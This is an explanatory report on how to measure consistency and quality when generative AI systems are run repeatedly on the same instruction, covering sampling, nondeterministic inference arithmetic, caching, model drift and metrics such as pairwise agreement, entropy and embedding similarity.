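# Measuring consistency and quality in repeated outputs from generative AI systems

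## Two properties of repeated outputs: consistency and quality

A generative AI system is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material in response to an instruction. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text. A generative AI system will often produce different outputs when given the same instruction several times. Consistency is how far those outputs agree with one another. Quality is how correct or useful each output is, judged against something outside the set of outputs. Researchers measure both by running a system repeatedly on the same instructions, but measuring quality also requires that outside standard. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

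### One output is one sample

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, single characters or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes the process, the model has a probability for every token it could produce next. A sampling method selects one of them, the system appends it to the text, and the process repeats. If "drive" has a probability of 0.7 at the decisive step and "walk" has 0.3, then about seven attempts in ten will come out as "drive". A single output is one draw from all the outputs the model could have produced. (Sampling is only one of the reasons outputs vary.)

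A single output can mislead about how a model usually answers. In early 2026, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models got it right on a single call. Opper then called every model ten more times, and only 5 of those 11 were right every time. Sonar, one of the 11, was wrong on all ten repeat calls. GLM-4.7, which had been wrong on the single call, was right on six of the ten.

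### The item-by-run table

Everything that follows rests on one table. Each row is an item, meaning one fixed instruction, question or task. Each column is a run, meaning one independent execution of the system on that item, with nothing carried over from earlier runs. Each cell holds the output and a score from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. Here is an invented one for a shop's help desk, with the scores in brackets:

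| Item | Answer key | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does express delivery cost? | €9 | €12 (0) | €12 (0) | €12 (0) |
| When does the shop open on Saturday? | 10:00 | 10:00 (1) | 9:00 (0) | 10:00 (1) |

Comparing the outputs in a row with each other shows how consistent they are, and comparing each output with the answer key shows their quality. The system is perfectly consistent but always wrong in the first row, and less consistent but mostly right in the second.

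*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming problems, uses the same layout. Each cell holds a 1 if that run's code passed an automatic check and a 0 if it failed. The average of a row estimates the item's success probability, the chance that a single run on it is correct. Accuracy is the average of the row averages. In the shop table, the row averages are 0 and 2/3, so the accuracy is 1/3.

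Consistency can be computed from the outputs alone, whereas measuring quality requires an answer key or scores. This makes consistency much easier to measure, and on some tasks it is the only one of the two that is easy to measure. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, had models summarise customer feedback into a short list of themes, a task with no single correct list. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 records and the same questions, ten times per question, and matched themes that two runs shared but had named differently. On average, 76.5% of the themes in a pair of lists had no match in the other list. For two lists of five themes, that is roughly one theme in common. The result does not show whether any of the lists was a good summary, and Bagal and colleagues state that their paper "measures stability, not correctness".

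Consistency has to be measured by comparing the answers to each question across runs, not the total scores. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a set of Arabic-centred models, gives scores from three runs of each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs. The scores were therefore mostly stable, but the models may still have given different answers, because changes on individual questions can cancel out in the total.

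Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured both consistency and quality. They put each question of MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to the small model Llama 3 8B Instruct ten times. At a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), accuracy averaged 0.634, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Although accuracy barely changed between runs, the model gave the same choice in at least nine of the ten runs on only 62% of the questions.

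### Trueness and precision

Measurement science has used the terms trueness and precision for this distinction for decades. The standard definitions are in *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 1994. Trueness is how close the average of a large number of results is to the true value or an accepted reference value. Precision is how close independent results are to one another under stated conditions, and ISO specifies that it "does not relate to the true value".

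Suppose two kitchen scales are each used three times to weigh an object of exactly 1,000 grams. The first reads 1,019, 1,020 and 1,021. It is precise, but its average is 20 grams too high. The second reads 970, 1,000 and 1,030. Its average is exactly right, but its readings vary widely. The first scale has a systematic error, which recurs in every reading and remains however many times the object is weighed. The second has random error, which changes from reading to reading and shrinks when the readings are averaged. The first scale's owner can't discover its error by repeating the measurement, and has to test the scale with a weight whose mass is already known.

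Consistency corresponds to precision, and the stated conditions matter as much for language models as for scales. ISO separates repeatability (the same method, operator and equipment, within a short time) from reproducibility (different laboratories, operators and equipment). For a language model, repeatability is agreement between identical runs made close together in time. Reproducibility is agreement when a stated condition changes, such as the day, the server, the wording or the model version.

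The analogy is limited because the ISO document covers only results on a continuous scale, and answers such as "walk" and "drive" cannot be averaged. The nearest substitute for an average is the modal answer, the one the system gives most often to an item. ISO also uses "accuracy" to cover trueness and precision together, whereas in AI evaluation it means the share of runs that are correct. This report uses the AI evaluation meaning from here on.

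Where no better reference value exists, the ISO standard accepts the mean of a specified population of measurements. When there is no answer key for a language model's outputs, the equivalent would be to treat the model's own most common answer as correct, but this measures only the model's agreement with itself, which is consistency rather than quality.

### Four combinations

The car wash question produced every combination of the two properties, with one instruction and ten identical calls per model.

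*Consistent and right.* Gemini 3 Pro answered "drive" ten times.

A model can be consistent and wrong. GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer, "walk", all ten times, and 32 other models were also wrong on every call. Explanations could still vary when the choice did not. In Opper's *10x run results*, one model that chose "walk" every time mentioned the hassle of parking in one output but not in another. Whether those outputs count as the same depends on whether one compares the choices or the full texts.

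GPT-5 was inconsistent and mostly right, answering "drive" seven times and "walk" three times. It explained in the "drive" answers that the car has to be at the car wash, but wrote about fuel efficiency in the "walk" answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent and mostly wrong: it gave the correct answer, "drive", four times and "walk" six times. Its correct outputs contained the full argument, so the model could produce it, but on most calls it produced a remark about the short distance instead.

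These labels depend on the prompt as well as the model. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, got all four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the prompt, using a 100-metre version of the question and 20 runs per prompt. The bare question produced 0 correct answers out of 20. A role description plus facts about the user and the parked car produced 6. The same role description plus an instruction to write out the situation, task, action and result in order produced 17, and everything together, with some further background, produced 20. So an item has to include the whole instruction, including any hidden system prompt.

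Consistently wrong outputs can mislead people because stable outputs look trustworthy. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times for the top 20 genes in a borderline range of significance. Riasat scored the overlap between lists from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). All three models scored 1.00 against their own earlier lists, so these scores could not be used to rank their accuracy. Against the list from a standard statistical program, Gemini 3 scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00.

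How common each combination is depends on the model, the questions and the settings. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They found that 84.5% of cases were consistent and right, 5.2% consistent and wrong, 6.8% inconsistent and right, and 3.5% inconsistent and wrong. They measured consistency as agreement across altered versions of a question, such as paraphrases and translations, which is a harder test than repeating the same question word for word.

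Pinhanez and colleagues used identical repeats to measure how temperature changed the shares of questions a model got consistently right and consistently wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistently right on 58% of questions and consistently wrong on 22%. At 1.0, those figures were 43% and 7%. Much of the consistent error had become inconsistent error, but accuracy fell only from 0.645 to 0.616.

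The relationship between consistency and quality is less clear when quality is graded rather than marked right or wrong. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports two runs of Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web connections, makes a site safe. Both outputs earned a quality score of 9 or more, but one stated that HTTPS guarantees encryption and validation of the domain, while the other stated that it guarantees encryption only. These claims cannot both be right, so at least one of the high scores probably did not reflect a mistake, which became apparent only with a second run. In another case, two runs of Gemini 3.1 recommended the same default file permissions for Linux, but only one added stricter settings for private data. Both outputs may well deserve their grade despite this difference.

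More consistency is not always better. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be poorly suited to its job.

### Three systems with 60% accuracy

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each answer ten questions from the shop's customers, five times per question.

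- System A is always right on questions 1 to 6. On each of questions 7 to 10 it gives the same wrong answer every time.
- System B is right in three of the five runs on every question, and its two wrong answers differ from each other.
- System C is always right on questions 1 to 6. On each of questions 7 to 10 it gives five different wrong answers.

Two of the ten questions are enough to show the pattern. Question 1 asks how many days a customer has to return a lamp (30), and question 7 asks how many years the guarantee lasts (2). A cross marks a wrong answer.

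| System | Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A | 7 | 1 ✗ | 1 ✗ | 1 ✗ | 1 ✗ | 1 ✗ |
| B | 1 | 30 | 14 ✗ | 30 | 60 ✗ | 30 |
| B | 7 | 3 ✗ | 2 | 2 | 1 ✗ | 2 |
| C | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 7 | 1 ✗ | 5 ✗ | 3 ✗ | 10 ✗ | 4 ✗ |

Each system is right in 30 of its 50 runs, so each has an accuracy of 60%. A leaderboard would list them as tied.

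The shop's customers would not think A, B and C equal. A tells everyone who asks about the guarantee that it lasts one year, which is wrong, and asking again only makes the mistake more convincing. However, one check against the shop's policies is enough for a manager to find and correct A's four errors. B may get any question wrong on any day, so a manager can't list its errors in the same way, and two customers with the same lamp may hear different return periods. But B's errors are random, so a customer who asked each question five times and took the most common answer would be right on all ten. Asking C each question twice is enough to tell which ones it gets right, since its answers match on the first six questions and never on the last four, but asking more times will not produce the correct length of the guarantee.

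Agreement between runs is therefore stronger evidence of a correct answer for some systems than for others. When two runs of B or C agree, their shared answer is always right. Two runs of A always agree, but their shared answer is right six times in ten.

(B is tidier than any real system. If every run had an independent 60% chance of success, only about a third of the questions would show exactly three right answers out of five, and on some the modal answer would be wrong.)

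### Agreement in answers and agreement in outcomes

"Consistency" can mean two things when a system answers the same question repeatedly. Answer consistency is agreement between runs in what the system answered, and outcome consistency is agreement between runs in whether the answer was right or wrong. System C's five answers to question 7 are all different and all wrong, so on that question it has the lowest possible answer consistency but perfect outcome consistency.

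A simple way to put numbers on both is to take every pair of runs on an item and count the share that agree. Five runs make ten pairs. On each question B has three pairs of matching answers, all among its right ones. It has four pairs with matching outcomes, because its two wrong answers also count as a match. Averaged over the ten questions, the three systems come out like this:

| System | Accuracy | Answer consistency | Outcome consistency |
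|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Accuracy separates none of the three and outcome consistency cannot tell A from C. Answer consistency does separate them, but on its own it doesn't reveal that the outputs A repeats are sometimes wrong. (Plain shares of matching pairs also include agreement that would arise by chance, which is one reason researchers use more elaborate coefficients.)

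Rabanser and colleagues use a stricter scale for outcome consistency in their study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. For each task, they take the success rate p over the runs and compute (2p − 1)², then average the results over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Systems A and C score 1 on this measure. System B, with p = 0.6 on every task, scores 0.04, the lowest possible score with five runs. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two. They consider an agent that succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks far more manageable than one that succeeds unpredictably 60% of the time on every task.

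Measuring outcome consistency requires an answer key, because two runs must be scored before their outcomes can be compared. Without a key, an evaluator can measure only answer consistency. The two measures coincide when an item has only two possible answers, as the car wash question did, because there is then only one way to be wrong. A study that used only yes-or-no questions could therefore never find a system like C.

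## Why the same instruction produces different outputs

Outputs differ between runs mainly because systems choose tokens at random, because the arithmetic behind the token probabilities can give slightly different results each time, and because models and the data they draw on change. A user can often switch off the random choice with one setting, but usually has little control over the other causes.

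### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The system then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. T is the temperature, which sets how much the differences between scores matter. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an invented customer-support agent that has four possible next steps for a refund request, each treated as a single token:

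| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. At a temperature of 1, the agent is about three times as likely to look up the order as to escalate the case. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares that ratio, to about ten. Raising it to 2 brings the ratio below two. Denials occur about once in a thousand runs at 0.5 and about once in 13 runs at 2.

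To pick a token, the system draws a number between 0 and 1 and checks which token's share of that interval it falls in. The number comes from an algorithm that starts from a value called a seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities always give the same token. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

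Small chances of a different token add up over a long output. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a 200-token output would have only a 13% chance of using the most likely token every time. One different token can change everything after it, because the model computes each new set of scores from the text so far. In a chat, this may change only the wording, but in an agent, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a few tokens can decide whether a database query covers only "active" records or "pending" ones as well, and the agent then continues from different results.

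### Arithmetic that depends on the other requests

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but Atil and colleagues (2024) showed that its outputs often still differed. They ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with settings that were supposed to be deterministic, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The study is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones it tested and later work has explained much of the variation.

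Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits (in a format called floating point), so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

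*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, disputes a common explanation for why the order changes between runs when a language model generates text. According to that explanation, graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations in parallel and the parts finish in an unpredictable order. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, while multiplying one row on its own gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows.

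Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the GPU programs split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The order of additions in one person's request therefore depends on how busy the server is. A different order usually changes the token scores only slightly, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher and therefore which one greedy decoding picks.

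Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This first difference did not affect quality, since both birthplaces are correct. When the lab repeated the test with GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. This is strong evidence that the outputs had differed because the order of addition changed with batch size. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it should not be taken as a typical rate.

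In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, then ran them again on a server handling several at once. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first differing token, however, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

The same arithmetic also affects runs at higher temperatures, by slightly changing the token probabilities from run to run. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these probabilities directly on four models and on GPUs from two manufacturers. Batching changed the probabilities noticeably when they lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of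 the GPUs can also change outputs, especially in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

### The cost of identical outputs

Fixing the order of additions makes a system slower, because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short outputs with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and 42 seconds with the fixed-order version, a slowdown of 61.5%. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a similar program. The two tests used different programs and outputs of very different lengths, so the smaller slowdown may not be entirely due to a better method. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

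Gond and colleagues object that the slowdown affects everyone on the server, including users who don't need identical outputs. In their test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and the rate fell to about 415. They propose generating text the fast way, then recomputing it in fixed-size blocks only for the requests that need identical outputs. If a token doesn't match, the system discards everything after it and continues from there. With one deterministic request in 11, this kept the rate at 911 tokens per second.

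The deterministic modes also do not remove all variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, how the server divided up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier work. The modes in vLLM and SGLang mostly passed on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B every version they tested failed some comparisons of each kind. The test was strict because it compared the raw scores bit by bit, and many such differences would never change a token.

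Caching can substantially change what an agent does. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so servers cache the intermediate results for the part they have already processed and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of this reuse on 80 tool-use tasks, using greedy decoding and one request at a time to rule out sampling and batching. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. Switching it on changed what the model Qwen2.5-7B did in 37.4% of task runs with 16-bit weights, and in 82.5% with weights compressed to about four bits, as people often do to run models on their own computers.

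The server in these tests behaved predictably for a given cache. But the cache's contents depend on what the server processed earlier, and users can't include them in a request. The effect on quality was much smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, reusing the cache made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

### Changes over time

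A model can change while its name stays the same. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, according to a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. The provider can also change the system prompt, the safety filters or the hardware without telling anyone.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily test designed to catch such changes. The test has about 100 short tasks, such as identifying a bird from a photograph or decoding a word, and costs around $50 per run. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, scores moved enough to change the models' ranking. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August. No model showed a steady rise or fall.

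It is hard to say how much of this was real change, because each model attempted each task only once per run, and ordinary variation between runs would also move the daily scores. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, a gap of roughly one task, so a single different answer could swap their order. Several attempts per day would have shown how much scores vary within a single day.

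In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped between the 26th and the 27th, and on the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the two are connected. The announcement shows that the model changed, but the drop was small and followed an unusually high score, and chance alone would often produce such a drop.

Systems that use tools can also produce different outputs because the outside world changes between runs. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed can't keep a web page or a database row the same. An agent may take the same action twice and get different search results, or a service may time out on the second run. Sometimes the correct answer changes too. One of the questions Cummins-Mburu and colleagues use is "What date is it today?", and a model that gave the same answer on two different days would be wrong at least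 once.

### What counts as a repeat

With so many things able to change, a study has to say what it held constant. In this report, a repeat is a run that meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | What stays the same in a repeat |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The exact text, along with any attached files or images |
| System prompt | The full text, including retrieved documents and stored memories |
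| Settings | Temperature, limits on sampling, reasoning effort and maximum length |
| Tools | The same tools, returning the same results to the same calls |
| Model | The same version, not merely the same name |
| Context | A fresh start, with no earlier questions or answers |
| Time | Runs close together |

Runs measure repeatability when they meet every condition, and reproducibility when a researcher deliberately changes one. GardenBench sends the same requests each day, so it measures reproducibility across days.

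The table omits server load and cache state because users of a hosted model can neither set nor see them. Any variation they cause is part of the repeatability that users get in practice. The table also omits the seed because repeats need separate random draws, or there would be no sampling variation to measure.

Tool results are the hardest condition to meet. Researchers can record the results once and play them back, which isolates the variation that comes from the model. If they want to know how consistent the system will be for real users, they should leave the tools live and report that they did. (A grader can add variation of its own even when the outputs are fixed.)

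Each repeat needs a fresh context, which is easy to overlook. Asking the same question five times in one conversation doesn't give five true repeats, because from the second time on, the model's input includes its earlier answers.

### Why rewording is a different test

Treating paraphrases as extra repeats would be a mistake, even though they ask for the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show why in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They took questions from four sets of factual and mathematical problems and had a model rewrite each one in several ways. Automatic checks removed rewrites that changed the meaning, and human reviewers agreed with those checks on 92% to 98% of the pairs they looked at. Then 13 models, most fairly old or small by current standards, answered every version with settings meant to be deterministic.

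Faghih and colleagues found that average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, but results on individual questions were much less stable. For one model, 47% of the questions produced at least two different results (right, wrong or not attempted) across the different wordings. The result for the original wording differed from the most common result on up to 23% of questions. Qwen3 1.7B had this 23% disagreement on one set of questions, yet its accuracy on that set was the same whichever of the two results was scored, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

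Under greedy decoding, repeating any one of these wordings would have produced nearly the same output each time, apart from the arithmetic effects described above. So a model can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be right or wrong depending on how someone phrases the question. Conversely, if a model answers "drive" in 70% of runs whatever the wording, its answers vary between runs but don't depend on the wording. A study that runs each paraphrase once at a normal temperature can't distinguish these cases, because both produce a mixture of answers.

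### Determinism is not reliability

Because sampling causes so much of the variation, fixing the seed or using greedy decoding can make the outputs identical, but it does not make them correct. Qin and colleagues define a deterministic system as one that produces bit-for-bit identical scores whenever the prompt and the sampler's starting state are the same. They state that their definition does not cover correctness.

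Fixing the seed also hides how much a model's answers vary. Suppose a model answers the car wash question correctly in 70% of runs. With a fixed seed, it gives the same answer every time, either "drive" or "walk" depending on the seed. Someone who ran it 100 times would see perfect agreement and might conclude that the model was certain, even though all 100 runs repeated the same random draw.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, which may not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model opens its reply with "Walk" 40% of the time, "Drive" 35% of the time and "Take the car" 25% of the time. The model would recommend the car in 60% of sampled runs, but with greedy decoding it would say "Walk" in every run.

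Determinism is still useful for finding bugs and for letting other people check a result, and it is compatible with measuring variation. LMSYS's version of SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request, even at temperatures above zero. A researcher can run an item with ten different seeds, record the seeds, and get ten real draws that someone else with the same setup can reproduce exactly.

A fixed seed does less to keep a deployed model's answers consistent than it seems to, because customers will not all word the same question the same way. Faghih and colleagues' results suggest that they could still get different answers.

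## Deciding when two outputs count as the same

Two outputs can give the same answer in different words, or share most of their words and contradict each other. Every consistency figure therefore depends on a rule for deciding which outputs count as the same. Suppose the shop tests a new system on question 7 from the earlier example, how long a lamp's guarantee lasts, and gets these outputs:

| Run | Output |
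|---|---|
| 1 | The guarantee lasts 2 years. |
| 2 | Your lamp has a guarantee of 2 years. |
| 3 | The guarantee lasts 24 months. |
| 4 | The guarantee lasts 2 years, or 3 if you register the lamp. |
| 5 | The guarantee lasts 1 year. |

Most people would probably say that the first four outputs agree and the fifth does not, but a program that compared the texts character by character would count all five as different.

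### Four rules, from strict to loose

Under the strictest rule, outputs count as the same only if their text is identical. A computer can apply this rule without judgement, which makes it suitable for testing deterministic software, but the rule also picks up differences that nobody would care about. In the data-processing tasks in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), outputs failed an exact text comparison about 1% to 7% of the time. When a language model judged whether the differing outputs were equivalent, more than 99% of outputs counted as the same.

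A looser rule compares only the answer, which a program extracts from the rest of the text. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, report one agreement rate for the raw text and another for the extracted answers. What counts as the same answer depends on the task. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), two outputs match on a multiple-choice question if they choose the same option, and on a mathematics problem if their final answers are mathematically equal, whatever the reasoning. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) proposes rules for other types of output, such as a tolerance for numbers and the same top items for a ranked list. (For an agent, researchers may compare the end state of the task or the sequence of actions that led to it.)

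Extraction can create differences by accident, since a program that copied the period from each output in the table would treat "2 years" and "24 months" as different answers. A third rule, identical meaning, avoids this problem. To apply it, researchers often use a model that detects entailment, meaning that one text follows from another. Two outputs mean the same if each follows from the other. Runs 1, 2 and 3 pass this test, but run 4 fails because its extra year for registering does not follow from the other outputs.

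Under the loosest of the four rules, two outputs count as the same if they are compatible. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, call two outputs incompatible if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both". An honest shop assistant could give the output of run 1 to one customer and that of run 4 to another, since run 1 only leaves out something that run 4 includes, but could not also tell a third customer that the guarantee lasts one year.

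Criteria for matching outputs have no fixed order from strict to loose. If a program extracts only the chosen option from a multiple-choice answer, two outputs can match even when their explanations contradict each other.

### Turning groups into a number

A sameness rule sorts the runs on an item into groups. If there are n runs and group k contains n_k of them, three formulas summarise how consistent the outputs are.

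Pairwise agreement = Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

One measure of consistency is the share of all pairs of runs whose outputs fall in the same group. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses it for a task in which models turn written requirements into logical formulas, with five runs per requirement.

Modal share = (largest n_k) / n

This is the share of runs that gave the modal answer.

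Entropy: H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, where p_k = n_k / n

Entropy is zero when all the runs fall in one group, and it rises as they spread over more groups or spread more evenly. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of groups. For example, two equally common answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats, and e^0.69 is about 2.

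Semantic entropy is entropy calculated over groups of outputs with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, mainly to warn that an answer may be wrong. Their version groups outputs by entailment and weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its outputs, as *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains. Users of hosted models often can't see those probabilities, but they can use the share of runs in each group instead.

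Here are the shop's five outputs under each rule:

| Rule | Groups of runs | Pairwise agreement | Modal share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Identical extracted answer | 1, 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Identical meaning | 1, 2, 3 / 4 / 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Compatible positions | 1, 2, 3, 4 / 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same outputs, yet pairwise agreement ranges from 0 to 0.6 depending on the rule for counting two outputs as the same. A reported "60% consistency" is therefore hard to interpret without that rule.

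For systems A, B and C from the earlier example, pairwise agreement is the answer consistency already given (for B, 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.3). The other two measures put the systems in the same order:

| System | Pairwise agreement | Modal share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The measures can also differ on whether two questions got equally consistent answers. Suppose a system answers each of two questions five times, and three of the five answers to each question are correct and identical. The two wrong answers match each other on the first question but differ on the second. The modal share is 0.6 on both questions, but pairwise agreement is 0.4 on the first and 0.3 on the second.

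Modal share and entropy also depend on the number of runs, so comparing them between studies with different numbers of runs is risky. With two runs, the modal share can't fall below 0.5. With five, entropy can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61, however varied the system's outputs are. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem because, on average, it equals the chance that two new runs would agree, regardless of the number of runs.

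Some rules don't sort outputs into clear groups. "At least 1 year" is compatible with both "1 year" and "2 years", which are incompatible with each other, so it could go in either group. Numerical tolerances cause the same problem. If answers within 0.5 of each other count as the same, 10.0 matches 10.4 and 10.4 matches 10.8, but 10.0 doesn't match 10.8. Pairwise agreement can still be calculated, because it needs only a yes or no for each pair. For the other two measures, someone has to decide which group each borderline output belongs to.

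### Different words, same recommendation

Two rules for deciding whether outputs are the same can give very different results, as a study of medical advice shows. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues (2025) asked each chatbot nine clinical questions about lumbosacral radicular pain, which spreads from the lower back into the leg. One was whether patients should use belts or corsets. They asked each question three times, in separate chats, and used plagiarism software to measure how much text the answers shared. The median overlap ranged from 26% to 68%, and their preset scale classed anything below 50% as "unacceptable".

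Two trained reviewers then graded each answer's recommendation as "should do", "could do", "do not do" or "uncertain". Each reviewer gave mostly matching grades to the three answers to a question, with a kappa between 0.70 and 1.00 depending on the chatbot and the reviewer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. So each chatbot usually made the same recommendation each time, even when its answers shared little text.

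The reviewers graded the three answers as a set, which may have made their grades more similar. They also agreed less with each other than with themselves, with a kappa of only 0.54 for ChatGPT-4o. Newer versions have replaced these April 2024 chatbots, but low text overlap would be just as hard to interpret today. Stable recommendations were not necessarily good advice, since the chatbots' most common recommendations matched the clinical guidelines on only 33% to 67% of the questions.

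### Embedding similarity

Reading every output is slow, so many studies use embeddings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. Texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows a and b line up:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between the vectors representing two outputs is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Averaging it over all pairs of runs gives a consistency score like pairwise agreement, except that each pair gets a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no.

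Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, used this method on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu that they adapted from Reddit discussions. They put each question to both models 30 times at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-5 scored 0.932 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.968, and the study describes both as "semantically stable sources" on the topic.

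Scores of this kind tend to be high whatever the outputs conclude, so these near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Thirty answers about bird flu and breastfeeding will all mention the virus, milk and infants, so their arrows will point in much the same direction even if their conclusions differ. Dalla Pria and colleagues also rescaled the cosine to run from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result, so two unrelated texts with a cosine of 0 would score 0.5. GPT-5's 0.932 corresponds to an ordinary cosine of 0.864.

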